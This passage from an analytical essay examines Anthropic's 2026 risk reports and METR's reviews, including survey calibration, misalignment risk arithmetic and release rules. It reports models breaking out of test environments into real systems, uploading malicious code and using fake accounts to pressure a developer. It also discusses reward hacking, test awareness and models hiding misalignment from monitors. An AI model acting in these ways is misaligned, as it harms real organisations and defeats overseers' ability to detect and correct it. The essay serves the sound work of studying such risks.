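| The same would be true if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence, since many people would have had a motive to try. But the months of public use came after the release, so they couldn't have informed the decision in February.

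The outside evidence also affected the grades. METR reserved its worst grade, "critical", for problems that would make it disagree with a key conclusion, and gave it to none of Anthropic's claims. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and given a "critical" grade if the answers were not good enough. A reader who looks only at the table could therefore think better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

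Several of METR's objections are to the warrants. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an argument for this, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance if models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction. This objection is especially strong because Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry, in the same report, apply to models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as to those that automate it. The survey was about replacing a researcher, so it provides little evidence about acceleration.

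In its original review, METR counted the missing answer as a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR dropped this issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version of METR's review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from them. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block a review has a reason to soften it. METR said it wanted companies in future reviews to have only the right to remove sensitive information.

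The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reached a similar view of the release from the system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that "the system for that has broken down".

### Asking experts properly

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people and reporting how long each had used the model and in what form. But a larger sample would not correct a bias that all respondents share.

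The survey's wording was one possible source of such a bias. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", naming the stricter safety level the model might have triggered, and told respondents that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could easily tell which answer their employer expected. A neutral version would ask for the probability without mentioning the decision or what anyone expects.

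Survey respondents should answer alone first, as in the Delphi method, so that a confident or senior colleague can't influence everyone at once. Anthropic collected separate first answers, but it should then have questioned all 16 respondents in the same way and published the results from before and after the questioning.

None of this shows whether the respondents are good at such estimates. METR doubted that they were because of its own 2025 experiment, in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, yet afterwards the programmers still believed they had been about 20% faster. The same overestimate of AI in Anthropic's survey would have produced too few answers of "unlikely". But METR was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge how much good tools might improve it, and they could err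 in either direction on that question.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this, known as Cooke's method or the classical model. Each expert answers some "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know and the expert does not. For each one, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low one, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting bands in proportions p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organisers compare these with the actual proportions s over N questions:

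2N × Σ s × ln(s/p).

The larger this number, the worse the fit. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 seed questions, three experts might score as follows:

| True values in each band, from lowest to highest | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
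| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

A second score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges, because a range like "between zero and a billion" usually contains the right answer but is too wide to be useful. An expert's weight in the final estimate is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so the third expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Statisticians disagree about how much these weights improve on a simple average.

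Anthropic could use this method if it asked staff to estimate a quantity. It might set aside 50 week-long research tasks and ask staff how many of them Opus 4.6 would complete after three months of work on its tools. The seed questions could be about earlier models, whose results Anthropic could already have measured. After the three months, it could also score the forecasts for Opus 4.6. But people who forecast test results well might not forecast catastrophes well.

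### How far careful forecasters disagree

In 2025, Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, which describes a large exercise of this kind, a tournament held in 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in several dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. They first gave exact probabilities on their own, then spent months debating in teams and revising their answers, with prizes for persuasive arguments and accuracy.

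The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% for specialists and about 2% for superforecasters. Individual estimates differed by more than the medians did, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

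Exact percentages and independent first answers show that people disagree, but they don't resolve the disagreement. If Anthropic had asked both groups for the last probability in the calculation above, its estimate of the risk could have changed by a factor of eight depending on which group it believed, and "very low" might have described only one group's answer.

By 2025 the organisers could score the short-term forecasts, but the scores have not yet shown which group to trust. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had been far too sceptical, the superforecasters more so. Across all the short-term questions, however, forecasters' accuracy had little relation to how much long-term risk they saw.

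### The August report and METR's second review

Within months, Anthropic had models for which the February argument was harder to make. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, says that the company surveyed 18 people about a model called Claude Mythos Preview and was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model. By then, a model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition covers the kind of danger that METR had said the February argument missed.

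Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of 15 July. It still has no agreed probability for this risk, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Substantial numbers of engineers now said that AI might be able to replace junior staff within several months. In February, this had been a minority view that disappeared after follow-up messages.

Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that the company's staff had solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. These scores understate how much of the staff's past work the models could do, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably from the test. The 85% threshold is a judgement, like the 0.6 threshold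 in February. When Opus 4.6 passed the February threshold, Anthropic turned to other evidence, and it could do the same if a model reaches 85%.

The August report provides more of the evidence about other fields that METR requested. Anthropic looked at robotics, biotechnology, energy and several other fields, and mostly found little acceleration so far. This evidence is limited, however. The estimated 10% speed-up in robotics came from one interview.

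Anthropic treats a doubled pace of AI progress as an early warning of a far more extreme outcome, in which automated research produces the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in computing power within a year. A company can therefore cross the early-warning threshold while the immediate risk is still low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

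For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used not only a survey but also extensive internal data and staff interviews provided by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

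Those figures aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which counts only the acceleration due to automation. Suppose the pace had doubled and automation explained 60% of the increase. Automation alone would then have raised the pace to 1.6 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold. If the pace had tripled, the same share would give 2.2 times, which is above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

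The estimate surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, who had doubted that companies would produce strong safety cases, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. One surprise is weak evidence about anyone's calibration, but it is a reason to give wide ranges when forecasting how soon AI will automate research.

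Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe some of what was missing. METR also said that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation. METR had much better evidence in the autumn than in the spring, but readers mostly had to trust its judgement of that evidence, whereas they had been able to see the weak spring argument and judge it for themselves.

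Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic would soon have the seed questions that Cooke's method requires if it asked its staff to predict each new figure before measuring it.

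## Anthropic's arguments that the risk from misaligned models is low

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published a series of reports arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was "very low" or, in the latest version, "low". A misaligned model is one that would act against its developer's wishes if it had the chance. Misalignment is harder to assess than research ability, because Anthropic's staff could watch a model try to do research, but a misaligned model might hide its misalignment. The August argument has eight numbered claims with many subclaims, so it looks more like a conventional safety case than the argument about automated research did. It states its conclusions in words, without probabilities.

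### From the pilot report to Mythos 5

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed.

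Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached nearly the same rating with a longer argument. It started with what Anthropic expected before testing, based on earlier models, the behavior that training rewards, and how hard researchers had found it to make a subtly misaligned model on purpose. It then gave the results of an alignment assessment, a collection of tests and investigations of how a model behaves. It also claimed that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. If this claim were false, good results would mean little, since the model might have faked them.

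The ratings changed as follows:

| Date | Models | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

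In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but had no word for the new level, so it kept the old word and added a comparison. The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the risk as "low", but on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Someone who had read only the summary could not have noticed the error.

The April report also separately assessed several relevant abilities, including reasoning that leaves no trace in the model's written text, keeping a secret, and acting carefully and decisively. By August, weakness in such abilities had become the first of the eight claims. The argument therefore depends heavily on what models cannot do, like the 2024 cyberattack template, and will become harder to make as models improve.

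### The August argument in full

Mowshowitz quotes or paraphrases most of the August report's definitions. The report calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published constitution for its models. This includes computations behind harmless-looking outputs but excludes honest mistakes. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that under this definition a model could start a disaster without being misaligned, for instance by carelessly training a new model that turns out to be dangerous.

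Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists, and otherwise "unknown". It is "pervasive" if it affects such a broad range of situations that it ought to appear during training or testing, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe:

- holding back effort on safety research in general, or sabotaging particular pieces of it;
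- planting backdoors in code, or bad examples in training data, that would help later misaligned models;
- copying itself to outside computers, or running unnoticed inside Anthropic's own systems;
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations, after allowing for whatever prevents it. It splits the risk from these eight routes into three parts: known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment, and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. Each part is a product:

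risk = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented.

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so it shows which quantities matter but nothing about their size. The eight claims are meant to supply the sizes:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to test and oversee them. In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and picking the right moments to misbehave.
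2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low. Models that misbehaved seemed to be trying too hard to finish their task, not pursuing a hidden aim.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models did not show it, models that researchers misaligned on purpose were easy to spot, the training methods probably did not produce it, and the alignment assessment did not find it.
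4. The expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. The reasons are weaker versions of those for Claim 3, together with the number of things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe.
5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment. A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would probably catch at least one.
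6. Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient, so the eight routes cover enough of the danger.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone builds in deliberately is low, because this would be hard to do unnoticed and few people would have a motive.

Claims 2 to 6 fit into the formula like this:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
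|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, after allowing for likelihood | Low |

None of the eight claims is an estimate of how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do if it existed. A cautious reader should assume the harm would be large, in which case that part of the risk can be small only because of the other two factors.

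### What "unlikely" and "low" mean

The definitions Mowshowitz lists all concern misalignment. He knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, so he expects the conclusion to be "kind of vibey".

People read such words very differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, gave an early example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. His office had told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". His colleagues had all approved the phrase, but when he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

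Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, from 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from its reports. Readers typically chose probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

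US intelligence agencies use a scale that gives each term for likelihood a probability range. For example, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. These ranges can show how multiplying several terms increases vagueness. Anthropic does not use this scale, so what follows is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk.

Take unknown pervasive misalignment, which Anthropic calls "very unlikely". Suppose that it would be "likely" to lead to a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. The scale has no entry for "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, so treat this as "likely" too, which leaves a 20% to 45% chance that mitigation fails. The lowest and highest products are

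0.05 × 0.55 × 0.20 ≈ 0.6%,

0.20 × 0.80 × 0.45 ≈ 7%.

The three ratings together allow a thirteenfold range, although none alone covers more than a fourfold range. Anthropic would presumably say that even 0.6% is too high. If it uses "very unlikely" to mean one in 1,000, the range becomes 0.01% to 0.04%. Two people could therefore both read the report correctly and arrive at figures hundreds of times apart.

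Claim 5 has a related problem. Anthropic's main argument about dangers it could still reverse is a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would likely make several attempts, monitoring would likely cover many of them, Anthropic would likely detect at least one, and it would then likely be able to limit the harm. If "likely" means 55% to 80% at each step, the whole chain has a probability of only 9% to 41%. For the conclusion to be "likely" as well, each step needs a probability of about 86%, which is "very likely" on the same scale. As in any such chain, these figures are minimums, but Anthropic could have avoided the question by giving a rough probability for each step.

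### Four lines of evidence that share an assumption

Anthropic bases Claim 3 on four ratings. It says that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and that the way it trained these models and experiments with deliberately misaligned models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

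Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if each could have revealed misalignment that the others missed. But most of this evidence is that no misalignment was seen, either in earlier models or in the assessment of these ones, and a model that could hide its misalignment would have looked aligned in both cases.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide it. The tests are otherwise perfect, so they catch every misaligned model that can't hide and never accuse an aligned one. A model can then pass either because it is aligned (probability 0.9) or because it is misaligned and hides it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If it passes, the chance that it is misaligned is

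0.01 / (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1%.

More tests of the same kind do not reduce this figure, because a model that can hide from one can hide from all of them. If each test instead had its own separate 10% chance of missing a misaligned model, the doubt would soon vanish:

| Clean tests | Chance of misalignment if the tests fail separately | Chance if one ability defeats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
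| 2 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, but even partial dependence between the tests makes clean results much weaker evidence. Suppose half of each test's 10% chance of failure comes from an ability that defeats every test, and the other half is bad luck that is independent for each test. After four clean tests, the chance of misalignment is still 0.55%, about 500 times what it would be if the tests failed independently.

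According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims depend on Claim 1 and would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. The evidence for Claim 1 also comes mostly from tests, and a model that was good at hiding things might deliberately do badly on them. Mowshowitz finds some reassurance in a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, which the model would have to get past in a different way. He also notes Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. That could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model hiding something.

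The 1.1% result rises almost in proportion to the probability that a misaligned model could hide. If tests have made Anthropic too confident that the model lacks covert abilities, and that probability is actually 50%, the result becomes 5.3%.

Evidence about training helps more because it bears on the original 10%. If a good understanding of what training rewards lowered that to 2%, a clean record would leave a doubt of about 0.2%, even with the same 10% chance of hiding. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models provide some evidence of this kind, since they suggest that severe misalignment doesn't arise easily by accident. Anthropic adds that the misbehaviour in those experiments was obvious, but this is less helpful because researchers learn little about subtle misalignment from obvious cases.

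The same example shows a problem with Claim 6. After perfect tests, the only misaligned models left are those that can hide their misalignment. Mitigation that depends on noticing something wrong is therefore least likely to work in the cases Claim 6 covers. Mowshowitz rejects the claim for this reason, though he grants that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim. Anthropic could still rely on measures that work without detection, such as limiting what any model can access, but it should not treat its monitoring as fully effective against this type of misalignment.

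### Evaluation awareness

A model may only need to recognise a test to look better than it is. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, and its main disagreement was that such evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.25%, and the company could honestly report a fourfold improvement.

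XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in one cybersecurity exercise. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Better behavior in the tests alone cannot settle this, because it would be expected under either explanation.

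In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", but still held that awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a lot, and more so if the model is dangerously misaligned. He is right that the misaligned case is the one to worry about. An aligned model that recognises a test has no bad behaviour to suppress, so an experiment on aligned models would find that awareness makes little difference, even though it could make a large difference in misaligned ones.

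One experiment in the August report comes close to testing this directly. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means, which often meant "reward hacking", or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. On a set of coding problems, this altered model hacked much less when researchers presented the exercise as a test for reward hacking, and it often wrote in its reasoning that passing the test meant not hacking. The original model's hacking rate did not change significantly.

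The experiment shows that a reassuring result about awareness in one model may not carry over to another, though it does not show that Mythos 5 or Model 2 behaves this way, because the researchers created the aim on purpose. The experiment also weakens the distinction between Claims 3 and 4. As Mowshowitz points out, the narrow condition that triggers context-dependent misalignment could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, which would be rare in a laboratory but common elsewhere.

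Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem for chatbots, but most of the eight routes involve agents with access to a company's systems, and these agents are much harder to test by replay.

### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, a different problem arose when models mistook real situations for tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

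Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and explains how the company found all four. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. This search missed a set of transcripts that staff discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

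Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The designers of the wider search also knew what the four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than unknown incidents.

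In each case, Anthropic or its evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the partner's set-up had connected it to the internet. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is normal for such tests. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide anything.

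In a separate incident, which AISI reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 had been asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident can't be blamed on a faulty connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

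In a letter to Congress, Anthropic at first described the incidents as a consequence of the misconfiguration rather than "evidence of misaligned goals". The letter is included in a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

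These incidents fit Anthropic's description of known misalignment in Claim 2, since the models were trying to complete the tasks they were given. That is some evidence against a hidden aim. It is less reassuring about harm, because a model that breaks into a real company to finish an exercise has done damage whatever its motive. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the AISI transcripts when it published the August report, so its rating of the harm from known misalignment left out the case with the most misbehaviour per run.

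The four break-ins also bear on Claim 5, which relies on catching at least one of several attempts. The models hid nothing, yet Anthropic noticed none of the break-ins until July and took about seven months to notice the first. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should be sure that the company would notice subtler behaviour. Anthropic has a partial answer, because the break-ins happened in a partner's test environment, whereas Claim 5 is mainly about the use of models inside the company, where automated monitors review a large share of the activity and pass the most worrying cases to staff. The break-ins therefore don't directly test the monitoring that Claim 5 depends on, but they do count against the general assumption that open misbehaviour gets noticed.

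Claim 7, that the eight routes cover enough, may be weakened the most. Most of the routes involve a model that deliberately commits sabotage, escapes or corrupts something important. In Mowshowitz's account, the harm at OpenAI was mostly incidental, and it included damage to the company's process for training models. He argues that handling eight dangers already listed is little evidence about a ninth, because the developer prepared for those eight.

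The August report gives its own example in the section on biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found its February report had never considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic thought this gap was very unlikely to have increased the real risk, but it changed its February rating for weapons from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. The same reasoning applies to misalignment, where the list of things to check also comes from Anthropic.

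### Why the rating rose when the argument had not changed

The August report concludes that the risk from the eight routes is "very low" if its claims are right, but rates the risk as "low" out of caution. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

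This may look inconsistent, but a careful assessor could do the same after losing some confidence in the argument. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 3% if it is flawed. An assessor who sees a 5% chance of a flaw should put the overall risk at

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.25%.

If some embarrassing incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 20%, the overall risk becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 3% = 0.68%.

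The risk has nearly tripled even though the assessor hasn't changed any step of the argument. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company whose argument gives a very small risk should focus more on whether the argument is right than on further reducing the risk that remains if it is. Reducing the 0.1% to zero would lower the second total only to 0.6%.

General caution is only part of the explanation. The incidents also weakened particular claims, and after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident in at least one of them, the subclaim based on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had lowered the ratings of those claims and derived the total from them. Readers could then have seen which parts of the argument Anthropic trusted less and what evidence would restore its confidence.

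Even without the break-ins, the rating could not have been "very low" under the report's own claims. Anthropic's total includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Claim 8 rates as "low", and, as Mowshowitz points out, a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic's remark that the arguments still supported "very low" therefore makes sense only for the other part of the risk.

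Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium", and says that reading the arguments left him slightly less confident that it was low, because he had expected better ones. He agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. Neither he nor Anthropic attaches numbers to these words, so they may disagree about the models, or only about what "low" means.

### METR's three reviews

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating each time it reviewed the argument, but the amount of evidence it had varied widely. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, including drafts with and without redactions and other unpublished material from Anthropic. Anthropic also asked its own Stress-Testing Team for a separate review. Both groups could see all the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were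 justified, and both agreed that the risk was very low.

The claim reviewed in 2025 also covered future models that stayed within stated limits. This is useful for a company that releases models often, but the reviewers had to judge whether the argument would hold for models that nobody had tested.

For the March 2026 review, METR (2026) again had an unredacted report and other non-public evidence. It also had its own measurements of the length of tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and early results from unpublished tests. Despite its concern about evaluation awareness, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March, three weeks after the first version. METR also reviewed the revised report and published an account of how its two reviews differed.

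Neither Anthropic nor METR knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. METR could hardly have found out, because it depended on Anthropic for the records and Anthropic had not noticed. Agreement between a company and its reviewer is weaker evidence when both rely on the same records, just as four tests provide little more evidence than one when a single ability would let a model defeat them all. Anthropic found the January incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR to examine, so outside review can help even before the reviewer has read anything.

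The third review examined the most elaborate argument, and its reviewers had the least access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect METR's conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

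A review of this kind can test whether the conclusions follow from the claims, which is useful because the argument's total depends on eight of them. Testing whether the models are as bad at hiding things as Claim 1 requires would take access to the models, the transcripts and the staff who ran the tests, which this kind of review doesn't have. Jurkovic and colleagues note that METR agreed to the review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect future reviews to have different terms.

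## European and company rules for release without a probability

Someone still has to decide whether a rating such as "low" is good enough for release. If there were a trusted failure probability, the rule could be a simple limit, like the one failure in 10,000 demands that Sizewell's designers set for their protection software. Without one, the EU's and Anthropic's rules both have the developer present an argument instead. The rules differ most in what the developer has to do if the argument isn't good enough.

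### Risk tiers and strong arguments

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from these models' abilities. The safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Developers who sign it agree to release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

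Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate doesn't have to contain a number. It can be one word, such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" would count. It can also be a pair of ratings, such as an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact, or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

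The decision depends more on "tiers", which the developer defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For biological weapons, for example, a developer might define one tier as explaining published methods, the next as helping a graduate complete laboratory work that would otherwise fail, and a third as replacing a scarce expert. The developer also describes in advance the safeguards each tier requires.

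Tiers classify models by what they can do, which testers can determine, because nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. Using tiers to decide on release assumes that a model at a given tier, with given safeguards, poses an acceptable risk. Developers have to justify that assumption, but the code doesn't specify how strong the justification must be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also starts from capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" about the outcome. For instance, if a model has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, its developer should argue that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. That claim resembles the top claim of a safety case. Anthropic doesn't define "strong", and it acknowledges that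 developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's plans for itself are weaker. It promises to publish its monitoring practices for misaligned models and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet its own recommendation on such models but does not guarantee that it will. The first version of its policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, that version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

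Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay, which apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it clearly leads the field with such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about competitors' unreleased work. It expects to often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, and will then use its own judgement.

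Anthropic has also signed the EU code, promising to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. This promise resembles the unconditional commitment Anthropic removed from its own policy, but Anthropic decides what "acceptable" means.

### Safety margins

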